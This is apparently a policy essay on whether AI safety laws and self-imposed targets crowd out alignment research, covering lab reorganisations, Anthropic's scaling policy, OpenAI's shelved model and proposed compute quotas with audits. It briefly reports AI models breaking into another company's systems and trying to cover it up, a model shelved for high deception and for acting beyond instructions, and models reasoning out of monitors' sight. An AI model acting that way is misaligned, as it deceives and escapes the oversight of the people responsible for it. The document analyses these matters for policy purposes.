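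The two models differ in when the firms agree on a price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they settle the split of revenue before the developer invests, so the developer gains nothing by saving the specialist work that the law requires. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates after investing. If its AI model is already fairly safe, the agencies have less to do and will pay a higher fee, so the provider still has a reason to invest.

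The downstream firms in the two papers also respond differently to a safety shortfall. Without a binding floor, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same 0.25 regardless of how safe the developer's model is. Tsoy's agencies make up the whole shortfall, because accidents cost them money and each extra unit of training costs the same as the last. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

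Labs often set prices after training a model, which is closer to Tsoy's order of events. But Tsoy's agencies can fix whatever the provider leaves undone, and a real company may not be able to. A maker of clinical-notes software can filter what a model writes, but it can't easily retrain a model it can access only through the lab's servers. If the lab did less safety work, its customers probably couldn't make up all of the shortfall.

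Strict floors have drawbacks in Tsoy's model too. They reduce profits, so agencies may do without the chatbot, and the provider may leave the market if its fees no longer cover its costs. Tsoy assumes the regulator enforces the floor perfectly, which no AI regulator can yet do.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. The exclusion matters because the agencies invest in safety to avoid costs they would bear themselves. Most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people who had never dealt with the agency or the provider, so neither would have enough reason to make up for the other's neglect. Tsoy's result is therefore weak evidence about the dangers that frontier safety laws mainly address.

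Both papers assume that a firm knows how to buy more safety. Neither separates testing from open-ended research, so a legal minimum that raises safety investment in either model might still take researchers away from alignment work in practice.

### Keeping the floor from becoming a ceiling

A regulator could announce years in advance that the legal minimum will rise on a schedule, whatever the labs achieve in the meantime. If the required refusal rate will rise from 90 to 97 percent in two years anyway, a lab gains nothing by hiding a method that reaches 97 percent today. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that both regulation and the expectation of it stimulated invention in sulphur dioxide controls, and that regulation did more to induce invention than public research spending did.

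A schedule is harder to write for AI, because nobody knows which tests will still be informative in four years. Labs would also need to believe the regulator would keep to it. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, in *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, argue that a government can sometimes do better by threatening stricter rules without making them certain, and that such a threat can be credible. Their argument challenges the view that labs always need more certainty, since a firm that knows exactly what the rule will be can stop improving once it meets that rule.

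Legislators can also keep liability alongside the rule. In the example of the lab that did 20 units of safety work, a floor of 12 was harmless until it came with immunity. A law could let courts treat compliance as evidence, but not conclusive proof, of reasonable care, though the Honda case shows that judges may still read a detailed rule as a reason to dismiss claims. For small companies that couldn't pay large damages, Rogers suggests compulsory insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check their safety practices.

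The effect of liability on safety investment depends on whether the liability is new. In an extension of Tsoy's model, making the provider pay for harm that nobody paid for before increases safety investment if more training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost may reduce investment by making the business less profitable. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, which the provider raises to cover the added cost.

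The law can also give credit for better methods, as the EU code does by letting labs use alternatives that are at least as safe. But a lab that uses a more thorough test will often find more faults in its model, and if those faults count against it immediately, it will prefer the old test. A regulator could promise that results from a new test would carry no penalties for the first two years, provided the lab published the method and fixed any serious danger it found. The imaginary lab's alignment researchers could then help with compliance by finding what the current test misses. Work that might never lead to a test would still earn no credit.

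## What AI labs have done with and without rules

In May 2024, before the American and European laws on frontier AI applied, OpenAI closed its main team for open-ended alignment research. The Superalignment team had started in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with four years to find out how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge was for this team's work. Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week, and OpenAI moved the other researchers to different teams.

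Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its other work.

If Leike is right, this cut fits the funding argument, since no law required the research. But a duty to run weapons tests probably wouldn't have saved the team, because other people at OpenAI ran those tests. The team's end may also have had causes besides money and computing. Six months earlier, Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

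### Closures after Superalignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. It closed in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left to do more independent work. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team. Its head, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and the other six or seven members moved elsewhere in the company, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. A spokesperson said those members were doing similar work but couldn't say exactly where.

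OpenAI's Preparedness team did work much closer to what the law now requires. It assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. OpenAI split up the team weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with one person responsible for biological risk and another for cyber risk. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but no single team now has a view of all the risks.

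The team's leadership had been unsettled for two years. Its first head moved to another job in mid-2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Two executives then oversaw the work, but one left the company and the other went to run recruiting. OpenAI was looking for a new head in December 2025, days before California's SB 53 took effect. The search may have been preparation for the law, but OpenAI also had reason to fill the post without it, because the team had no permanent head.

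SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI split up the team. The law required OpenAI to follow its published framework but didn't specify which staff had to do the assessments. This weakens the second step of the funding argument, which assumes that a legal duty makes a team hard to cut. A company may have to keep doing the assessments but still be free to break up the team. Breaking it up isn't necessarily worse for safety, since a cyber specialist who works beside the engineers may notice dangers that a separate team would miss.

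Reassignments also make it hard to measure how much research a lab loses when it closes a team. If seven researchers join other teams and spend half their time on their old subject, the lab has lost the equivalent of three and a half researchers on that subject, though its total staff is the same. If their new managers gradually give them other work, the loss grows without another announcement.

Competition may explain some of these changes better than regulation does. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026), ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT as rivals caught up. Those who left over the change included a vice-president of research, a model policy researcher and an economist, so the shift affected long-term research in general. *The trillion-dollar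 AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes similar pressure from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and they need steadily better models to justify those valuations.

### Applied research without a legal target

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to focus on a long-term programme to understand their mechanisms fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The announcement came eleven months after SB 53 took effect, so judging by the date alone, the shift could look like crowding out.

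Lindsey attributes the change to how the models behave rather than to a legal target. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported a similar decline in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. This makes tools that inspect a model's internal activity more urgent. Anthropic also needs the team to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up what they had done, which often depends on learning what the model was "thinking" at the time.

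Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a move over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems the team could solve directly, using experiments to measure progress. California's governor signed SB 53 in late September 2025, so the move probably began before anyone knew whether the bill would become law.

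Regulation could still have had an indirect effect. Anthropic has to report serious incidents to California, and a team that can explain what went wrong makes the report easier to write. Lindsey mentions the need to explain the causes of misbehaviour clearly to the public, and regulators would want the same explanation. But Anthropic would have had good reason to investigate a model that broke into other people's computers even without a reporting requirement.

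The work is still open-ended research, though it has become more practical and short-term. Anthropic's team also still does basic science on how models think and how training affects their behaviour in new situations. A study that attributed every move away from long-term research to the law would be wrong about two labs, which made their changes for scientific and practical reasons.

### Anthropic's targets for itself

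Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no law required one. The policy committed the company to introducing stricter sets of safeguards if its models reached certain levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The first of these stricter sets, ASL-3, included measures against both misuse and theft of the model.

Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the policy's third version that the target for misuse led the company to develop better classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. The safeguards went into use in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, believes Anthropic's models wouldn't have become so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) without something like the policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of the policy.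 It also helped get busy staff in other departments to cooperate, as they had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked.

This is good evidence that a definite target can direct skilled people to research as well as paperwork. It comes from people who helped write or run the policy, but they also describe targets that worked badly, which makes their account of the successful one more believable. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

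The security target, for example, led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company worked hard on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy the weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that ordinary security improvements got too little attention as a result. The target may have displaced other safety work rather than products or profits.

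The targets for more capable models were harder still. Anthropic had left most of the safeguards for these models undefined, but they were likely to include protection against attacks by governments. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the strongest level of security was "currently not possible". Karnofsky recalls that work on these targets lacked the urgency of work on ASL-3, because staff could either take on projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon.

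An unreachable target gives a lab little reason to work on it. Suppose meeting a target is worth 50 to a lab, and ten people could otherwise do work worth 15. If moving them to the target raises the chance of success from 30 to 80 percent, the move is worth 25, which is more than 15, so the lab should make it. If it raises the chance only from 0 to 2 percent, the move is worth 1, and the lab should leave them where they are. The second target may be just as clear as the first and much more important for safety.

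The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Such a finding could have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he says the pressure was enormous. The German banks that underestimated their borrowers' chances of default had the same kind of incentive, though Anthropic had written its own rule.

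Anthropic also found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. A legislature that tried to set a threshold for biological risk would face the same problem, and couldn't change the threshold as quickly as a company can revise its own policy.

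### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing alone if its safeguards fall behind. It argues that if it paused alone, rivals would continue and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

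Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. One goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and called it a research problem. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed it in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers.

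A goal like this is somewhere between a compliance target and open-ended research. Anthropic specified the result but didn't know how to achieve it, so its staff had to invent a method. A cautious lawyer would keep a promise like this out of a framework that SB 53 makes binding, and Anthropic addresses such laws partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The separation may let the company set more ambitious goals, but it also prevents regulators from penalising the company for abandoning them.

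Critics object mainly to the loss of the pause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Some people had understood the policy as a promise, and they have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky replies that nobody can predict AI well enough to write good fixed commitments years ahead. A bad commitment can take safety staff away from their most important work to comply with the policy, and they may follow its wording without achieving its aim.

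The critics and Karnofsky worry about different failures, and either could happen. Flexible goals help if the people in charge want to reduce risk and know more than they did when they wrote the policy, but a fixed commitment is more useful if those people are under commercial pressure to lower the goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0, so a researcher planning a three-year project could not treat the policy's current wording as a guarantee.

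### Why OpenAI held back a model

OpenAI also changed its own rules in 2026, but during an emergency. After the break-in at Hugging Face and evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI was also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

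OpenAI's response affected ordinary research as well as the large training runs it had paused. TechSpot reports that OpenAI suspended research in which its most capable models could run code or use the internet, then resumed some of it under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists alignment research, monitoring and secure research environments among the areas it was strengthening. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

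In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back with the user (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

No American or European law set a passing score for deception tests, so OpenAI enforced a standard it had chosen itself. This is evidence against the view that labs will act on safety tests only when a regulator requires it. But it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without regulation. By September the company was subject to SB 53 and new European enforcement powers, and it faced a possible case under American consumer law. A deceptive agent would also have been hard to sell to businesses. Any of these could have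 led managers to hold the model back.

The effect on research is also uncertain. OpenAI lost the revenue from a release, which might leave less money for everything. But alignment researchers have an unusually good case to study when a model fails an alignment test, and a manager who wants the next model to pass has a strong reason to fund their work.

The events of July and August 2026 make later changes at OpenAI very hard to attribute to law. The EU's enforcement powers began on August 2, only weeks after OpenAI's own models broke into another company's systems. If OpenAI doubled its alignment staff between June and December, anyone comparing only those two months would credit the law with all the new staff, even if the break-in prompted most of the hiring.

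### Before and after SB 53 and the EU code

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, grades companies' safety practices twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. For the summer edition (Future of Life Institute, 2026), seven experts graded companies on evidence collected up to June 3, two months before the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules. The table gives the overall grades from both editions and two of the summer grades by subject. The "existential safety" grade covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI, including technical safety research and support for outside researchers.

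| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

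The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is the most direct sign in the index that the laws changed what labs did, because the laws require frameworks and five competing companies expanded theirs at about the same time. But companies including Meta and xAI had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Meta released one in February 2025, and xAI released a draft that month and a fuller version in August, all before SB 53 passed. The laws probably explain some of the added detail but not the decision to have a framework.

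Better safety documents didn't always come with better safety work. xAI's framework earned a D, even though the graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company and no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that had crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds. The company's overall grade fell to an F. Meta's framework had more detail on how the company identifies risks, and Meta's overall grade rose slightly, but it also received an F for existential safety.

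Most companies in the table have a higher grade for their framework than for existential safety, and none has a lower one. This could be because labs put their effort into the documents the law requires and neglected research, or because writing a framework is much easier than working out how to control extremely capable AI. The summer grades alone can't distinguish between these explanations, since they don't show what the companies would have done without the laws.

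Companies' decisions about the EU code of practice don't match their grades very well either. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral, a French company, signed the code but came last in the index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed and took the top three places, but they had been publishing safety research for years and might have ranked as high without the code. Signing seems to be a poor guide to how much safety work a company does, at least before anyone can enforce the rules.

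The grades also have limits. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and a company that did good work privately but didn't answer could get a low grade. The experts choose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so a company's grade can change because their opinions changed, even if the company didn't. The grades also don't measure spending, so a lab could double its research staff and get the same grade if the researchers published nothing.

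During the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The graders complain that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The new laws required frameworks but not those promises, so companies could expand their frameworks while removing the most expensive commitment. The timing is consistent with companies moving towards the legal minimum. But Anthropic attributes its own change mainly to competition and the slow progress of regulation. If that is right, the law was too weak to make companies keep the promises, rather than the reason they abandoned them.

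Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for assessing labs' claims. But incident reports and risk frameworks won't show whether SB 53 changed research, because they don't record how many researchers a lab had or what other work those researchers set aside. A useful comparison would need staff and computing figures from before January 2026, divided into testing, reporting and open-ended research, and some labs or teams that the law affected less. There are so few frontier labs that one incident, like OpenAI's, could distort the result.

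### China's test questions

Chinese companies have much more definite targets. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company normally has to register it with the authorities, who look for evidence that it meets the national standard on generative AI. The standard took effect in November 2025 and kept most of the requirements in a technical document from early 2024. Each company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it regularly. The questions cover 31 risks, including threats to the state, discrimination, business misconduct and violations of privacy. The table shows the main pass marks.

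| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from the main bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last pass mark prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Luck can still help a model pass. A model that would refuse 93 percent of all forbidden questions has about a 10 percent chance of refusing at least 95 percent of a random sample of 300. Companies can also teach to the test by training their models on their own question banks, though officials may add other questions.

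None of these pass marks measures whether a model hides its aims or resists human control, so if the crowding-out argument is right, Chinese companies should do a lot of work on forbidden content and little alignment research. The Future of Life Institute's grades are consistent with this. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published safety framework, and all three received an F for existential safety. The graders said the companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership, and called leaving the whole problem to the government "complete passivity".

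Even so, the tests may not have displaced any research. Meta, xAI and Mistral also received an F for existential safety, and their home governments had no comparable question bank. Chinese labs have less computing power than their American rivals and might have put nearly all of it into catching up even without the standard. They may also do research that they don't publish, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud answered the institute's survey.

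The amount of work needed to pass is also unclear. If two engineers could do it in a few weeks, it would displace very little research, but months of checking and retraining for every new model could displace a lot.

Some Chinese companies go beyond the standard. The graders credited Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and taking measures against threats from models it uses internally. They also found that Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than other Chinese companies about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. No pass mark in the standard requires the company to measure that tendency.

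## Requiring a fixed share for safety research

A regulator who fears that legal tests will pull staff away from alignment research could require the research itself. The law would set the share of a lab's money or computing that must go to safety research, and the lab would choose the projects. Researchers could then study whatever seemed most important, and their work would count toward compliance. The crowding-out argument depends on the law giving no credit for open-ended research, but a quota would give that credit.

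### From a pledge to a proposed law

The best-known promise of this kind is OpenAI's 20 percent pledge to its Superalignment team. The pledge covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing in the first year and its total doubles every year. If it gives safety research 20 units a year, the share falls from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. If it spreads 20 units evenly over the four years, the share falls from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

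The difference never mattered, because OpenAI closed the team ten months later. Fortune reported at the time, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it 20 percent. OpenAI had published no accounts that would let outsiders check, and it faced no penalty for falling short.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as the economist Li Gan recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The measured share of Anthropic's research computing that goes to safety is about 6 percent. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, since a budget includes salaries as well as computing, and "ethical use" could cover work such as making hiring software fairer.

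*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests legally requiring American labs to devote at least 25 percent of their computing to safety research and 70 percent to serving customers, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum is one part of a plan intended mainly to slow AI development. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if labs spent all of it on capabilities, and rise once the rules seemed to work.

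No government has adopted such a quota. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. But Gan points out that the accord doesn't reserve any computing power for safety research.

### Who gives up the computing

A lab that has to do more safety research must take the computing from its customers or from capability research. Gan built a model to compare the two. It starts when AI can do all of a lab's programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the lab's computing doubles every six months. The lab divides its computing among capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that

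*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The rest of the model works as follows.

1. Progress depends on the square root of the computing in capability research. A lab that halves this share delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, partly because its total computing keeps growing.
2. Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger in every later month to *e*^(−*S*) of what it would have been. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing, because a lab also learns by watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent increases learning by about a fifth.
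3. Some danger builds up with every month that powerful models are running, and some comes with each advance, however slowly the lab makes it. Slower progress therefore adds months of exposure, but it also gives researchers more time to learn before each advance.
4. The dangers of all the months add up to a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan assumes a probability of 75 percent at full speed, which makes *H* about 1.39.
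5. A regulator picks the shares that minimise this probability. Customers can't lose more than 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have had during the period, and no stage of progress can arrive more than twelve months late.

A percentage point of computing supports the same amount of safety research wherever it comes from. Taking it from capability research also slows progress, and the extra time to learn makes the reduction in hazard 25 percent larger. But customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that capability research will no longer need once the period ends.

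Let *R* be the reduction in hazard from moving one point into safety research, and *C* the cost to customers. Capability research is the cheaper source when

*R*₁ / *C*₁ > *R*₂ / *C*₂,

where 1 stands for taking the point from capability research and 2 for taking it from customers. The table gives the baseline values for a lab that has already raised its safety share to 14.8 percent at customers' expense. The costs are in units of an index of how much customers value the service.

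| Source of the extra point | Reduction in hazard | Cost to customers | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the computing it later frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of that computing | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

If customers can use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's computing after the period ends, the computing for safety research should come from their share alone, because that gives up less. Below that level, some should also come from capability research.

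If the lab raises safety research to 14.8 percent of its computing at customers' expense and keeps it there, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it starts with more than a third of its computing in safety research and lowers the share in stages to 5 percent, the probability falls to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. When the full-speed probability is 25 percent, a similar schedule reduces it to 14 percent. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less early on, when the lab has less computing and weaker models. A law that set one fixed share for the whole period would give up almost seven percentage points of the possible reduction from 75 percent.

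### What depends on the calibration

The rule of comparing benefit with cost doesn't depend on Gan's numbers, but the probabilities do. The 75 percent starting point comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and 25 percent is a more optimistic alternative. Gan also took from that example the judgement that a year's pause at the start would cut the 75 percent to 40, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the period. In a version where it continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on customers' losses leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

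Capability research can also become the better source, even if customers could use all the freed computing, when it starts with more than 64 percent of the lab's computing. The same happens if customers gain little from additional computing, or if nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing. It also happens if the regulator is willing to reduce customers' service by more than about 30 percent, because each further cut hurts them more. The length of the period barely affects the choice, and the starting probability of catastrophe doesn't affect it.

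Anthropic's financial filing suggests that capability research at a real lab is above the 64 percent line. At least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include serving free users and internal use, so capability research could still be below 64 percent, but Gan takes the figure as a reason to slow capability research.

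If the law required only that a lab do more safety research, the lab might free up computing by cutting service to its customers. Anthropic has had more demand than it could meet, and Gan infers that it values computing for research above the revenue the same computing would earn. Such a lab would probably take computing from its customers first. Lifland and colleagues propose a 70 percent minimum for customers, which would prevent this by forcing the lab to shrink its capability research instead.

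In Gan's model, the regulator can see what all the computing is used for, and the lab has no aims of its own. The model therefore can't show whether a real lab would do more safety research or find a way around the quota.

### What counts as safety research

Suppose a lab has 100 units of research computing. It uses 6 for research that improves only safety and 74 for research that improves only capabilities. The other 20 go to mixed work, such as training a model both to write code and to be honest about whether the code works. A new law requires the lab to devote 20 percent of its research computing to safety.

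| How the law counts mixed work | Safety research before any change | Units the lab must move |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (narrow definition) | 6 | 14 |
| At half its amount | 16 | 4, if they come from capabilities |
| In full (broad definition) | 26 | 0 |

Under the broad definition, the lab could stop all of its pure safety research, because its 20 units of mixed work would satisfy the law on their own. The narrow definition would force the lab to change how it divides its research, but might lead it to cut the wrong work. If it took all 14 units from mixed work, it would have only 6 left for work such as honesty training, and its capabilities research would stay at 74. Counting half of mixed work would be a compromise, but the right fraction differs between projects, and someone would have to defend each one against a lab that wanted a higher figure.

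The overlap between safety and capabilities also matters in Gan's model. If a regulator has to fix the shares without knowing how productive safety research is, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if the regulator knew. Not knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities can raise that probability by up to 5.9 points in the baseline. If safety work does advance capabilities, it delays progress less than expected, so the regulator could have required more of it.

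Lifland and colleagues would make labs publish the results and code of everything they run on the reserved computing power, to avoid most arguments over what counts as safety research. A lab could still call a capabilities project safety research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Labs could withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions.

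Publication could make the research less useful. A lab that wants to protect its newest model might run its published experiments on an older or smaller one, which may not misbehave in the same ways. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say they are unsure of the best arrangement. They describe an alternative in which the research stays private, and auditors check that it is about safety and estimate how much it would improve the lab's main models.

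### Auditing the computing

Dean and Larsen propose a cap on capabilities research instead of a minimum for safety. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a lab's computing, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. A lab could comply by selling all the freed computing to customers, without doing any more safety research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay very rapid, AI-driven progress by a year.

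A quota would need much the same accounting as a cap. The lab would first log every job on its chips, recording which person or AI agent ran it, when, on what kind of chip and with which code or data. It would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs. The lab might publish the totals every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps thirty projects it classified as something other than capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report.

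Dean and Larsen count any work that helps capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The lab with 20 units of mixed work would therefore report 94 units of capabilities research and 6 of other research. Westover and Sheffield, who favour a similar definition, suggest dropping the exemption for safety research if auditors find it too hard to apply. Safety experiments would then compete with capabilities research for computing under the cap, so a rule meant to reduce danger could limit safety research.

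Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method could work against a lab determined to cheat. Even their stronger audits could be wrong by about 6 percent. If that is a share of all computing, a lab that reported using 25 percent for safety research might be using only 19, and one that reported 5 percent might be using none. Audits would therefore be better at enforcing the final quota in Lifland and colleagues' plan than the small initial one, which would have to rely more on publication.

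Two of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are computing outside the lab's accounts and capabilities work under another label. They warn that labs could exploit both without lying outright. If the lab with 100 units faces the narrow definition and runs 40 units of its capabilities research on computing that nobody counts, its total appears to be 60. It then needs only 12 units of safety research to reach 20 percent, so it has to move 6 units into safety research instead of 14.

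Lifland points out that a lab could also disguise its own research as customer use, or have a rival's public model do the work. Other kinds of limits on AI development have the same weakness. If labs could do AI research only with models that were some months old, auditors would still have to find all of a lab's computing to be sure that none of it was running a newer model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by Lifland and Dean, considers this rule and judges a cap on AI R&D compute to be about as good or slightly better.

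Dean and Larsen also list deception by executives and conspiracies that executives don't know about. They want labs to put the figures in the frameworks that SB 53 makes binding and later in financial reports, where a false statement could have more serious consequences. A chief executive who had to vouch for the numbers would have good reason to check them. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

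### Whether a quota would buy useful research

A lab could obey the quota in good faith and still learn little, because computing may not be what its safety researchers lack. Suppose the imaginary lab's forty safety staff now use 3 percent of its research computing. A 20 percent quota would give the same forty people almost seven times as much. They could study larger models and run experiments that needed more computing than they had before. But if they ran out of good ideas, they could use up the quota by repeating old tests at a much larger scale.

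This objection was stronger in 2023, when turning computing into research took more human work. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so a lab can use extra computing to run agents that write code, carry out experiments and analyse the results. People still have to choose the questions and notice when an agent's answer is wrong. Hiring theorists also wouldn't count toward a quota set in computing, though it would count toward one set in money.

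Even useful computing may have diminishing returns. Under Gan's assumptions, raising the safety share fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, would increase the rate of learning by about 62 percent. Nobody has measured the real relationship, and returns could be lower if labs lack experienced researchers, or higher if some important experiments are possible only on a very large scale.

A lab would get the same credit for a study that explained why models deceive people as for one that used the same amount of computing and found nothing. Refusing credit for failed projects wouldn't fix this, because honest research often fails, and researchers would respond by choosing questions with predictable answers. Their research would then resemble the narrow legal tests that a quota is supposed to improve on.

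Publication would give labs some reason to avoid filler. Dean and Larsen's thirty projects would be a random sample, weighted by the computing each used. A pointless project that took up a tenth of the relevant computing would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing in the sample. Outside researchers could then criticise it, although the lab would still have met its quota.

A limit on risk would reward results more directly. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best option if regulators could do it well. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each lab, and the lab would have to keep that estimate below a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The lab would get no credit for research that didn't lower the estimate. But Lifland and colleagues concede that such a limit may not encourage enough long-term safety research, because a lab can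 reduce this month's risk more quickly with better monitoring. A quota would give the same credit to a project that took five weeks and one that might take five years.

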